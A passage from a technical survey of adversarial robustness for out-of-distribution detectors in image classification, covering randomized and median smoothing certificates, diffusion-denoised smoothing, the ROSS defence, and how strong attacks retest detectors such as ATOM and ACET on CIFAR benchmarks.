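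$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac r\sigma\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. No other classifier with the same $p_A$ can lose more. The top class keeps its majority as long as this value stays above 1/2, which gives the certified radius that Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, restate:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With $\sigma=0.25$, a class that wins on 90% of the noisy copies has a radius of 0.32, and one that wins on 99% has a radius of 0.58. A class with less than half of the votes gets no radius from this formula. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour et al., 2025) gives a version that also uses the runner-up's probability $p_B$, with $R=\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$. At the same noise level, a class with 45% of the votes has a radius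 of 0.14 if the runner-up has 10%.

### A percentile limit for a score

Most OOD detectors return a real-valued score instead of a class. One could average the score over the noise, but the resulting limit depends on the score's whole possible range, so it is infinite for scores without a fixed range, such as those based on energy. If a confidence averages 0.20 over the noisy copies and $r=\sigma$, the limit is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.20)+1)=0.56$, even if the noise hardly changes the confidence. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) obtains a better limit by using the distribution of the noisy confidence scores as well as their average.

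Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, replace the average with the median. Let $h$ be a detection score that is high for ID inputs, and let $m(x)$ be the median of $h(x+G)$. Choose $a$ as the percentile $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ of the noisy scores around $x$, so that

$$\Pr\big[h(x+G)\le a\big]=\Phi\Big(\frac r\sigma\Big).$$

Whether a score is at most $a$ is a yes-or-no decision, so the formula for class probabilities applies to it. After any perturbation of length at most $r$,

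$$\Pr\big[h(x+\delta+G)\le a\big]\ \ge\ \Phi\Big(\frac r\sigma-\frac r\sigma\Big)=\frac12.$$

At least half of the noisy scores around the perturbed input are therefore no higher than $a$, and neither is their median.

For $r=\sigma=0.25$, the percentile is $\Phi(1)=0.841$. Suppose the noisy copies of an OOD image have a median confidence of 0.20, and 84% of them have a confidence of at most 0.24. No perturbation of length 0.25 or less can then raise the median above 0.24. The same argument shows that the median can't fall below the 16th percentile, so median smoothing can also protect ID inputs.

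Chiang and colleagues developed this method for object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture. With noise of 0.25 and a radius of 0.36, their best smoothed version of one pretrained detector had an average precision of 32.0%, compared with 48.7% for the original. The guaranteed average precision was only 4.2%. The certificate is probably loose, because an attack reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%. But the attack may have been weak, since it took 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy samples.

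The detector was not trained on noisy pictures, so a denoiser processes them first. The proof still applies because it treats the denoiser and detector as a single function. Without the denoiser, average precision on unperturbed pictures fell to 9.5%.

### Estimating the percentile

Finding the exact 84th percentile would require infinitely many noisy copies. Chiang and colleagues draw $n$ copies, sort their scores and choose one high enough in the list to be very likely to reach the true percentile. If that percentile is $\bar p$, the $q$-th smallest score reaches it with probability

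$$\sum_{i=0}^{q-1}\binom ni\,\bar p^{\,i}(1-\bar p)^{n-i},$$

which is the probability that at most $q-1$ of the scores fall below it. They use 2,000 copies and require 99.999% confidence. For the 84th percentile, this means using about the 1,750th score, although 84% of 2,000 is only about 1,683. With 25 copies, even the largest score reaches the true 84th percentile with a probability of only 98.7%.

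The remaining risk comes from an unlucky draw of noise, and an attacker can't increase it by choosing a better perturbation as long as the detector draws fresh noise for every query. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) points out this requirement for certified classification. If each limit has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong limits among 10,000 is at most ten. Interval bounds have no such error. A deployed detector also has to estimate the median from a finite sample, so its output can differ slightly from the certified median.

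### Converting between the two radii

An $\ell_\infty$ change of $\epsilon$ to an image with $d$ pixel values can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to $\epsilon\sqrt d$. For a change of 0.01, that is 0.554 on a CIFAR image and 3.88 on a 224×224 colour photograph. A smoothing certificate covers the whole $\ell_\infty$ ball only if its $\ell_2$ radius is at least this large.

An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25 on a CIFAR image covers every $\ell_\infty$ change up to 0.0045, little more than one brightness step. It also covers a change of 0.25 to a single pixel value, which GOOD's certificate at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.01 does not cover. Neither ball contains the other at these sizes, so comparing their radii directly is misleading.

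The table shows which percentile of the noisy scores limits the median for a CIFAR image.

| Noise $\sigma$ | $\ell_2$ length 0.25 | $\ell_\infty$ change 0.01 | $\ell_\infty$ change 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.4 | 99.9999985 | practically 100 |
| 0.25 | 84.1 | 98.7 | 99.9999999998 |
| 0.5 | 69.1 | 86.6 | 99.97 |
| 1.0 | 59.9 | 71.0 | 95.9 |

With little noise, a certificate for ATOM's radius of 8/255 would depend on scores so rare that no sample of realistic size would contain them. More noise brings the percentile needed for the certificate closer to the median, but it also obscures the image and makes detection harder. Training the detector on noisy images or removing the noise before detection can reduce this tradeoff.

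### Smoothing the decision to accept or reject

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) applies smoothing to OOD detectors based on the Dirichlet distribution. These detectors use a network that outputs positive numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$, which describe a distribution over possible class probabilities rather than a single set of them. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of all the numbers, and the sum roughly measures how much evidence supports the prediction. With two classes, (50, 50) and (1, 1) both predict 50% for each, but (50, 50) indicates a familiar, ambiguous input and (1, 1) an unfamiliar one. The OOD score is the spread of the distribution, measured by its differential entropy.

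Kopetzki and colleagues tested four such models with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data. For each model, they chose the threshold that best separated ID from OOD validation images. The threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no decision, which the theorem for classifiers covers. The table gives results from the October 2020 preprint for noise of 0.1. Each cell lists the share of images whose decision was both correct and certified, then the mean certified $\ell_2$ radius.

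| Model | Ordinary training, ID | Ordinary training, OOD | Training with noise, ID | Training with noise, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 83.2% / 0.26 | 3.7% / 0.10 | 1.5% / 0.06 | 97.5% / 0.28 |
| PostNet | 23.6% / 0.17 | 99.3% / 0.23 | 63.3% / 0.26 | 93.4% / 0.26 |
| DDNet | 63.7% / 0.24 | 27.9% / 0.17 | 68.6% / 0.26 | 86.3% / 0.16 |
| EvNet | 53.2% / 0.15 | 54.9% / 0.11 | 58.9% / 0.27 | 92.9% / 0.27 |

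After ordinary training, PostNet provably rejects 74.9% of CIFAR-10 images, which are ID, so its 99.3% on house numbers is less impressive than it looks. A detector that rejected everything would get a perfect score on OOD images, with the largest radius the sample allows. PostNet comes close to this at a noise level of 0.5, where it certifies every house number, with a mean radius of 1.37, but no CIFAR-10 images.

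The noise probably shifts ID and OOD scores in the same direction, past a threshold that suited clean images. Training with noise gives a better balance for three of the models, but PriorNet switches from accepting nearly everything to rejecting nearly everything. All the noise-trained models in the table certify less than 70% of ID images as ID, so their OOD results are not comparable with false positive rates at 95% TPR.

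Smoothing can nevertheless reach radii similar to GOOD's. When trained with noise and smoothed at a noise level of 0.5, EvNet certifies 85.6% of house numbers with a mean $\ell_2$ radius of 0.81, which covers $\ell_\infty$ changes of about 0.015. But it also provably rejects 34.2% of CIFAR-10 images. The published version of the paper, by Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), adds median smoothing and reports that median smoothing significantly increases robustness, while adversarial training has only a minor effect.

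### Diffusion denoising in DISTRO

Nicola Franco and colleagues' *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* describes DISTRO, which puts a diffusion denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier and keeps ProoD's certified discriminator. DISTRO chooses the diffusion step that matches the noise level $\sigma$ and subtracts all the predicted noise at once. Denoising repeatedly could replace details of the original image with invented ones.

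Hedayatnia and colleagues show what remains after such a single step. If the true noise is $\sigma\eta$ and the model predicts $\sigma\hat\eta$, the denoised image is

$$x+\sigma(\eta-\hat\eta).$$

The denoising error grows with the noise level and can take the image outside the classifier's training distribution. Searching for noise that confuses the classifier after denoising, and training the classifier on the resulting images, reduces this problem. In an OOD detector, the same error could make an ID image look OOD.

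DISTRO makes the classifier more robust on ID images, which ProoD leaves unprotected. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack at 2/255 is 73.3%, compared with 2.7% for ProoD, and accuracy on clean images is the same. The $\ell_\infty$ guarantee for OOD images comes from the discriminator and hardly changes, with an average GAUC of 59.5% compared with 59.6% for ProoD.

Under attack at a radius of 0.01, DISTRO raises the average AUC on CIFAR-10 from 64.2% to 83.2%. When Franco and colleagues retrained both methods with the same architecture and outliers, the AUC rose less, from 64.6% to 71.7%. They acknowledge that random noise in the denoiser makes standard attacks less effective, so part of the gain may disappear under an attack designed to handle that noise.

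Their $\ell_2$ certificate uses the fact that averaging over Gaussian noise limits how steeply the class probabilities can change. If the top class has an average probability $p$ above 1/2, then for every perturbation shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the highest class probability is at most

$$p+\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

This limit is 0.80 for $p=0.6$ but 1.47 for $p=0.8$, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The permitted perturbation also grows with $p$, so the radius varies from image to image.

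Franco and colleagues use these limits to compute what they call an $\ell_2$ GAUC, with noise of 0.12 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. On CIFAR-10, DISTRO scores 89.0% and ProoD 52.4%. These figures are not guarantees in the sense used for GOOD and ProoD, because the $\ell_2$ version uses the upper limit for ID images as well as OOD images and gives a score of 0 to any image whose $p$ is 1/2 or less. An OOD image with an uncertain prediction therefore counts as perfectly rejected, even though the method puts no limit on how far an attacker could raise its score.

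The formula increases with $p$, so comparing two limits gives the same result as comparing their values of $p$. Apart from ties at 0, the measure is therefore an ordinary AUC for the smoothed classifier on unattacked images. It indicates that denoising helps the classifier cope with random noise, but it is not a lower limit on performance under attack. ATOM has the highest $\ell_2$ figure, 97.2%, although an $\ell_\infty$ attack reduces its AUC to 44.7% in the same comparison.

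The earlier limit on an averaged score would give a valid GAUC, because it works for any $p$ and any fixed radius, but it would be weak at this noise level. For an OOD image with an average confidence of 0.30, covering an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.01 with noise of 0.12 would raise the limit to 0.99998.

### ROSS: smoothing without a certificate

ROSS uses median smoothing as a practical defence that requires no retraining. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, add noise of 0.1 to 25 copies of the input and compute an existing detection score for each copy. They then take the median score $S_{\mathrm{med}}$ and the median absolute deviation $\sigma_{\mathrm{med}}$, which is the median distance of the 25 scores from $S_{\mathrm{med}}$. The final score is

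$$S_{\mathrm{ROSS}}=\min(S_{95},S_{\mathrm{med}})+\max(0,\,S_{\mathrm{med}}-S_{95})\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\mathrm{med}}}\Big),$$

with $\lambda=0.05$. The constant $S_{95}$ is the median score that 95% of held-out ID images exceed.

The last factor increases the final score more for inputs whose scores stay stable under noise. If $S_{95}=0.6$ and two inputs both have a median of 0.8, the one with a deviation of 0.02 scores 1.3 and the one with 0.10 scores 0.9. An input with a median of 0.5, which is below $S_{95}$, scores 0.5 however stable it is, so ROSS does not raise the scores of OOD inputs that consistently score low.

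The bonus can't move an input across $S_{95}$, so a detector with its threshold exactly there makes the same decisions as the median score alone. But Stoica and colleagues report that the bonus lowers the false positive rate at 95% TPR from 53.8% to 45.8% on clean CIFAR-10 tests with the base score GEN. This is possible only if the threshold that accepts 95% of the test images is above the $S_{95}$ from the held-out images.

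OOD scores are usually less stable than ID scores on CIFAR-10, where stability alone separates ID from OOD images with an average AUC of 70.5%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the average AUCs are 34.4% and 38.4%, so ID scores are usually less stable there. The bonus makes almost no difference to clean detection on these two datasets, so any benefit must come mainly from the median.

Stoica and colleagues attacked each base score with 40 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an attack that raised the scores of OOD images reduced the AUC of the maximum-softmax baseline to 3.76%. With ROSS, the AUC was 52.65%, but the detector still accepted 89.83% of the attacked images. Under an attack that lowered the scores of ID images, the AUC was 52.29% for ROSS and 27.89% for the baseline. ROSS prevents the ranking from reversing, but at this radius it does little better than random guessing.

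The results depend heavily on the noise level. The table gives results for ROSS with the GEN score on CIFAR-10, under the score-raising attack at 8/255.

| Noise | Clean AUC | Clean FPR at 95% TPR | Attacked AUC | Attacked FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15% | 32.19% | 18.94% | 95.68% |
| 0.05 | 89.55% | 36.07% | 43.85% | 85.41% |
| 0.1 | 84.72% | 45.77% | 54.32% | 88.08% |
| 0.25 | 58.84% | 82.11% | 50.46% | 83.90% |

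At a noise level of 0.1, the detector accepts 14 percentage points more clean OOD images than at the lowest noise level, although Stoica and colleagues describe the loss of clean performance as minimal. At 0.25, clean detection is nearly useless, yet certifying an $\ell_\infty$ change of 8/255 would require far more noise, so detection and certification conflict in practice.

ROSS provides no certificate. If its noise is on the same 0 to 1 scale as the pixel values, 25 noisy copies could bound the median with 98.7% confidence for an $\ell_2$ change of 0.1. That would cover $\ell_\infty$ changes of only 0.0018, less than half a brightness step.

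The main attacks target the base score, not ROSS. In an appendix, Stoica and colleagues also attack ROSS directly by averaging gradients over random noise, but they report results only for five copies and a radius of 4/255. This attack was weaker than the standard one, leaving the AUC about three points higher. An attack on the full defence should be able to do at least as well as one that ignores it, so the optimisation may have worked badly. Stoica and colleagues accept that adversarially trained detectors such as ATOM may do better against stronger attacks.

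### The cost of many noisy copies

Processing 25 copies can add little time, because a graphics card can process them together. On an RTX 4060 Ti, Stoica and colleagues measured 11.4 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image for ROSS and 9.6 for the baseline. Larger images or a busier card would leave less spare capacity for the extra copies.

Certification needs far more copies. With the 10,000 copies per image used with DISTRO, certifying 1,000 OOD images takes ten million passes through both the diffusion model and the classifier. Park and colleagues report that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used up to 100,000 copies of each ImageNet image, which took about 110 seconds per image. At that rate, certifying 50,000 images takes more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card. Interval bounds need only about as much computation as two passes per image.

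Evaluating a detector on a certified test set requires this computation only once, but an operator who wants a certificate for every incoming image must repeat it each time. Several recent methods try to avoid that repetition. RRISE trains a second network to predict the outcome of the noisy votes from a single clean image, then lowers every prediction by a fixed margin chosen on separate calibration images. Park and colleagues report that its certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing, and that the computation it saves makes up for the training after about 100,000 queries.

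Zargarbashi and colleagues calibrate a quick test that approves or rejects a prediction. On ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.14, it reduces the total from 2,000 passes per image to 51, most of which determine the class. It certifies 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for ordinary smoothing. Running the full certificate on the images that the quick test rejects raises the share to 72.4%, but it also raises the average number of passes to 829 per image.

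The lower-compute test has a weaker guarantee than ordinary smoothing, which limits the chance of error for each image. The test only keeps the average share of wrongly approved predictions below a chosen level, 5% in this experiment, so errors could concentrate on one kind of image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the repeated noisy passes with a Dirichlet distribution computed from a single pass. This distribution only approximates the smoothed classifier, so the result's reliability depends on how accurate the approximation is.

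These savings are hard to transfer to OOD detection because RRISE and the low-compute test both assume that the calibration images come from the same distribution as the unperturbed test images. ID images can meet that condition, but OOD inputs come from unknown sources. An operator could calibrate on known outliers, but the guarantee would then cover only future inputs from the same source as those outliers.

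## Testing a detector with strong attacks

ATOM and ACET have no certificate, so the only evidence for their robustness is that attacks on them have failed. An attack can fail because no harmful perturbation exists within the radius or because the search missed one, and the measured AUC is the same in both cases.

### Why attacks fail around outliers

The same problem affects tests of ordinary classifiers, but it is worse for OOD detectors. Training on outliers pushes the network towards a constant output around each one, which can happen when a whole layer of ReLUs switches off. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can follow even a tiny one, but in a flat region the gradient is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

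Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that a network with good accuracy is unlikely to be flat over the whole ball around an ID image. Flat regions are more likely around OOD images, so an attack that works well on classifiers may work badly on detectors and make a weak detector look robust.

A network with one input value and two classes can show the effect. Let $x=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, with one hidden unit $g=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.55)$ and logits $f_1=40g$ and $f_2=0$. The unit is off at 0.5, so the confidence is 0.5 and the gradient is zero. PGD starting there never moves, however many steps it takes. But the unit switches on above 0.55, and at 0.6, which is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-2})=0.88$.

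A random starting point in this ball has a one in four chance of landing above 0.55, and PGD climbs from there to 0.6. With five random starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.75^5=76\%$. In an image with 3,072 values, the region with a useful gradient may fill a much smaller share of the ball, so even many random starts can miss it.

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran into this problem when they attacked their own digit classifiers. The usual random start changes each pixel by up to the full radius, 0.3 for MNIST. This often moved the image into a flat region, so they had to start within 0.01 of the original image instead.

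### Searching harder

The tests of GOOD and ProoD combine several searches, which fail in different situations. The table lists their main parts.

| Part of the test | GOOD | ProoD |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 500 steps, 5 restarts | 500 steps, 5 restarts (CIFAR only) |
| PGD with momentum | 200 steps (MNIST only) | 200 steps from 7 starting points |
| Starts from images that fooled other networks | Yes | Not listed |
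| Search without gradients | Not listed | Square Attack, 5,000 queries |
| OOD images per dataset | Up to 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |

The ProoD test uses a total of about 3,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries per CIFAR image. Chen and colleagues used 40 steps in their main test of ATOM and 500 in their strongest.

Every search has to optimise the score the detector uses to make its decision. For ATOM, this is the probability of the outlier class. For ProoD, it is the combined confidence, so an attacker has to fool the classifier and raise the discriminator's output at the same time. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* criticises the original evaluation of OSAD, another defence, for using an attack that targeted the class label instead of the detection decision. Resisting that attack doesn't show that the detector is robust.

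The starting point determines whether the search has a gradient to follow. For digits, Bitterwolf and colleagues increased the contrast as much as the radius allowed. With a radius of 0.3, this raises a pixel value of 0.8 to 1 but lowers 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.2 to 0. They found that such images were more likely to yield gradients. For photographs, Meinke and colleagues used seven starts. In one, they lowered the contrast by moving every pixel value towards mid-grey. Three others were random points from the whole ball, and the last three were the original image with a little noise.

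A step that is too long can carry the search out of a region with useful gradients. The momentum version of PGD therefore begins with a step size of 0.1 and checks the confidence after each step. If the confidence hasn't risen, the attack returns to the previous point and halves the step size. Otherwise it keeps the new point and multiplies the step size by 1.1. Ten failures in a row reduce the step size from 0.1 to about 0.0001. Auto-PGD, a widely used version of PGD, also adjusts its step size.

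A transfer attack uses perturbed images that fooled other networks. One of these images may lie in a region where the new network has a nonzero gradient, even if the gradient around the original image is zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues used them as starting points for further PGD on digits. Leaving them out made CEDA look much more robust than it was. On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, CEDA still had an AUC of 31.9% under the full test, compared with 11.0% for Outlier Exposure, although the two have almost the same training objective. The difference could be real, or the attack could still be missing perturbations that fool CEDA.

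Square Attack doesn't use gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that raise the score. It can therefore work where the gradient is zero, as long as some of the changes it tries raise the score.

For each image, the test then keeps the highest score found by any search. Computing a separate AUC for each attack and reporting the lowest would overstate robustness. Suppose an ID image has a confidence of 0.7, and one attack raises two OOD images to 0.9 and 0.3, while another raises them to 0.4 and 0.8. Each attack alone gives an AUC of 50%, because the ID image scores higher in one of the two pairs. Keeping the higher score for each OOD image gives 0.9 and 0.8, both above 0.7, so the AUC is 0%.

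### Checking the attack against a certificate

A certificate can also be used to test the attack. In the main comparison, ProoD's AAUC and GAUC differ by at most 1.4 points, and a weak attack would have left a much larger gap.

This check applies only to the network and images used in the attack. ProoD's classifier is trained with Outlier Exposure, which doesn't flatten the network's output around perturbed outliers and is easy to attack. An attack that works well on ProoD may therefore not work on ATOM, where adversarial training may have removed the gradients.

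The gaps for GOOD are much wider. On house numbers, the retrained GOOD80 has an AAUC of 76.8% and a GAUC of 43.4%. Meinke and colleagues think the attack is partly responsible, because it has to maximise confidence in an essentially random class. Gradient ascent tends to follow whichever class has the highest confidence at the starting point, even if another class could reach a higher confidence elsewhere in the ball. Attacking each class in turn would test this explanation.

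There is also direct evidence that the ProoD test can miss perturbations. Both groups attacked the original GOOD80 network for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.01, with CIFAR-100 images as OOD inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues' GOOD test reduced its AUC to 48.2%, but Meinke and colleagues' ProoD test reduced it only to 63.9%. The two GAUCs are almost identical, at 42.3% and 42.5%, so different test images can't explain the gap of almost 16 points. Transfer attacks may explain it, since only the GOOD test lists them.

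Results on uniform noise are even less reliable. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, ProoD has an AAUC of 87.0% on noise but a GAUC of only 12.1%.

### The released ATOM and ACET networks

Meinke and colleagues attacked the networks that Chen and colleagues had trained for their own comparison. These networks are DenseNets trained with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images and a radius of 8/255. The attacks used a much smaller radius of 0.01. Each cell gives the clean AUC and the AAUC in percent. "Other CIFAR" means CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 network and CIFAR-10 images for a CIFAR-100 network.

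| ID dataset | Method | Other CIFAR | House numbers | Classrooms | Blurred noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 93.7 / 14.4 | 99.6 / 8.6 | 99.7 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 91.2 / 80.5 | 95.3 / 87.6 | 98.9 / 95.0 | 99.9 / 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 64.3 / 0.2 | 93.6 / 0.2 | 97.5 / 9.3 | 98.5 / 15.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 79.8 / 0.2 | 90.2 / 0.0 | 96.0 / 2.1 | 92.9 / 0.3 |

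Three of the four networks have little or no robustness. On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure's AAUCs range from 0.4% to 15.2%, and ATOM's are somewhat better with the same outliers. On CIFAR-100, both methods fail almost completely on real photographs.

Chen and colleagues reported that ATOM's average AUC under attack was 88.94% on CIFAR-10 and 88.03% on CIFAR-100. Meinke and colleagues call the original claims "a case of gross overestimation of robustness". They exaggerate in describing averages of 88–89% as near perfect, but the two papers do contradict each other.

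The smaller radius makes the contradiction stronger, because the original test at 8/255 also allowed every perturbation within 0.01. The choice of OOD datasets can't explain it either, because house numbers were one of the six sets in the original averages. If their AUC is 8.6%, the CIFAR-10 average can be at most 84.8%, even with 100% on the other five sets. The reported average is 88.94%. For CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives at most 83.4%. The original attack must therefore have missed many harmful perturbations.

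ACET on CIFAR-10 is the exception, with AAUCs from 80.5% to 98.3%. Bitterwolf and colleagues had already found that ACET can withstand strong attacks on this dataset. Their own ACET network, also trained on Tiny Images, kept AUCs of 74.5% on CIFAR-100, 88.0% on house numbers and 91.2% on classrooms.

ProoD's guarantees with Tiny Images, from 41.9% to 55.8%, are far below these figures. Its AAUCs are below 58%, so its true worst case can't be much better than its guarantees. ACET's worst case may be much better, but nobody has proved that it is.

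ATOM's CIFAR-100 network is also surprisingly poor at detecting unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, with an AUC of 64.3% compared with 77.7% for an ordinary network. One possible reason is that its mining setting, $q=0.5$, skips the half of each draw that looks most like CIFAR-100. The network may then never learn that images as similar to CIFAR-100 as those in CIFAR-10 belong in its outlier class.

### Retraining both methods

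For their main comparison, Meinke and colleagues retrained ATOM and ACET with the original code but matched ProoD's conditions by using a ResNet-18, outliers from OpenImages and a radius of 0.01. The AUC columns again show clean AUC and AAUC in percent.

| ID dataset | Method | Accuracy | Other CIFAR | House numbers | Classrooms | Blurred noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 93.63% | 78.3 / 21.7 | 94.4 / 24.1 | 79.8 / 20.1 | 99.5 / 73.2 |
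| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 93.43% | 86.0 / 4.0 | 99.3 / 4.6 | 89.2 / 3.7 | 99.9 / 40.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 68.32% | 78.3 / 50.3 | 91.1 / 67.0 | 95.9 / 75.6 | 98.2 / 80.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 73.02% | 73.0 / 1.4 | 97.8 / 0.7 | 75.8 / 2.6 | 99.9 / 12.8 |

The results almost reverse those for the released networks. ACET loses its robustness on CIFAR-10, while ATOM becomes fairly robust on CIFAR-100. ATOM's AAUCs on photographs there range from 50.3% to 75.6%, far above both ProoD's guarantees of 17.3% to 22.5% and ProoD's AAUCs. ATOM therefore does better against the attacks tried, but its true worst case is unknown. It is also less accurate than an ordinary network, at 68.32% compared with 77.38%.

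Meinke and colleagues found that ProoD's guarantees on CIFAR-10 usually exceed the measured robustness of ATOM and ACET. They say this finding doesn't depend on retraining, because the released networks perform even worse. The released ATOM network does perform worse than the retrained one on three of the four test sets, but the released ACET network is far more robust than its retrained version.

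The choice of test images also changes the results greatly. The retrained ATOM network for CIFAR-10 would look almost perfectly robust if it were tested only on LSUN-resize and iSUN, where its AAUC is 98.4% and 98.8%. These are the two sets of shrunken scenes on which ATOM had done worst in the original tests. On LSUN-crop, the retrained network's AAUC is only 12.1%.

The retrained ATOM also does badly on held-out OpenImages pictures, even without an attack and even though it used OpenImages for training. Its clean AUC on them is 73.4%, compared with 84.0% for an ordinary network trained without outliers and 99.7% for Outlier Exposure. Under attack, ATOM's AUC falls to 22.3%.

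The best $q$ depends on the outlier collection, and Meinke and colleagues do not report choosing it again for OpenImages, so the settings may not have suited the new outliers. The retrained CIFAR-10 network is therefore weak evidence about how well a carefully tuned ATOM could perform.

At the standard threshold, which accepts 95% of ID images, even the more robust CIFAR-100 network offers little protection. The retrained ATOM accepts between 94.7% and 99.6% of attacked photographs on CIFAR-100 and at least 98.8% on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues reported 38.72% and 20.55% for their own networks, at the larger radius. ProoD does no better than the retrained ATOM at this threshold, so the result is no reason to replace one with the other.

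### Separating the possible causes

The effect of the attack is clearest here because Meinke and colleagues attacked the same released weights as Chen and colleagues. Meinke and colleagues don't report how much each part of their test contributed, so it is unclear whether the extra starting points, the adaptive steps or Square Attack mattered most. Running the original attack with more steps and restarts was not enough, since 100 steps with five restarts had reduced the released CIFAR-10 network only to 83.78% in the original tests.

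The test radius also affects the results. When Meinke and colleagues attacked the same retrained networks again at 8/255, even the more robust ATOM network for CIFAR-100 fell from 50.3% to 10.4% on CIFAR-10 images and from 67.0% to 15.2% on house numbers. ProoD's guarantees at this radius are slightly higher in both cases, at 13.7% and 16.9%.

The effects of the training radius, the outliers and the architecture are harder to separate, because all three differ between the released and the retrained networks. Including the ACET network from Bitterwolf and colleagues narrows the possibilities. The following table compares CIFAR-10 networks attacked at radius 0.01, with CIFAR-100 images as OOD inputs.

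| Network | Architecture | Outliers | Training radius | AAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET, Bitterwolf and colleagues | 8 layers | Tiny Images | 0.01 | 74.5% |
| ACET, Chen and colleagues | DenseNet | Tiny Images | 8/255 | 80.5% |
| ACET, Meinke and colleagues | ResNet-18 | OpenImages | 0.01 | 4.0% |
| ATOM, Chen and colleagues | DenseNet | Tiny Images | 8/255 | 14.4% |
| ATOM, Meinke and colleagues | ResNet-18 | OpenImages | 0.01 | 21.7% |

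ACET can be robust after training at either radius, so the smaller radius alone doesn't explain why the retrained version failed. Both robust versions used Tiny Images as outliers, which makes the choice of outliers a plausible cause. But on CIFAR-100, ACET trained with Tiny Images was still not robust, while ATOM became robust with OpenImages.

The training attack may also matter. Bitterwolf and colleagues used 40 steps of PGD during training and replaced ACET's original penalty with cross-entropy to the uniform distribution because it worked better. Chen and colleagues trained ACET with the same short attack as ATOM, yet only ACET became robust on CIFAR-10. A weak training attack therefore can't be the only reason ATOM failed.

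Chance probably plays a large part in how robust a trained network turns out to be. Meinke and colleagues observed that training ATOM and ACET gives inconsistent results and sometimes produces almost no robustness, but they did not publish how often this happens. Separating the effect of chance from that of the settings would require changing one setting at a time and repeating each run with several random seeds. Until someone does this, a good result for one trained network is not evidence that the same training method will work again.

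High accuracy can be a warning that a detector isn't robust. On CIFAR, the networks that kept high AUCs under strong attacks were all less accurate than ordinary networks. The released ACET network lost about three percentage points on CIFAR-10, and the retrained ATOM lost nine on CIFAR-100. The released ATOM networks matched or exceeded ordinary accuracy but were easy to fool, so they don't show that ATOM can be robust without losing accuracy. Lower accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, since the retrained ACET lost more than four points on CIFAR-100 and still failed under strong attacks.

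The loss in accuracy may depend on how difficult the task is. When house numbers are the ID data, the ACET network from Bitterwolf and colleagues has an accuracy of 96.0%, compared with 95.5% for an ordinary network. Its AUC on attacked CIFAR-100 images is 99.4% at a radius of 0.03.

### Attacks on in-distribution inputs

All these retests attack only OOD inputs. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* also attacks ID inputs, either alone or together with OOD inputs. When both can move, the worst-case AUC becomes

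$$\Pr_{x\sim P,\;z\sim Q}\Big[\min_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)}h(x')>\max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}h(z')\Big].$$

Suppose an ID image has a score of 0.90, an OOD image has a score of 0.60, and an attacker can change either score by up to 0.20. If the attacker changes only the OOD score, it rises to 0.80 at most and the detector still ranks the pair correctly. If the attacker changes both, the ID score can fall to 0.70 and the ranking reverses. The paper describes attacking both images as effectively doubling the perturbation budget.

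It excludes ATOM from its main comparison because ATOM protects only against attacks on OOD inputs, and uses ALOE as the baseline instead. This is a reasonable choice for a test that attacks both ID and OOD inputs, though ATOM's results on attacked OOD inputs already give an upper bound on how well the released networks can do in that test, because letting the attack also change ID images can only lower the worst-case AUC.

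Researchers disagree about whether a detector is wrong to reject an attacked ID image. In their work on ALOE, Chen and colleagues argue that an ID image with a small perturbation aimed at the classifier should still count as ID, while Meinke and colleagues would allow the detector to reject some of these images. An evaluation can therefore count the same rejection as an error or a success, depending on which view it follows.

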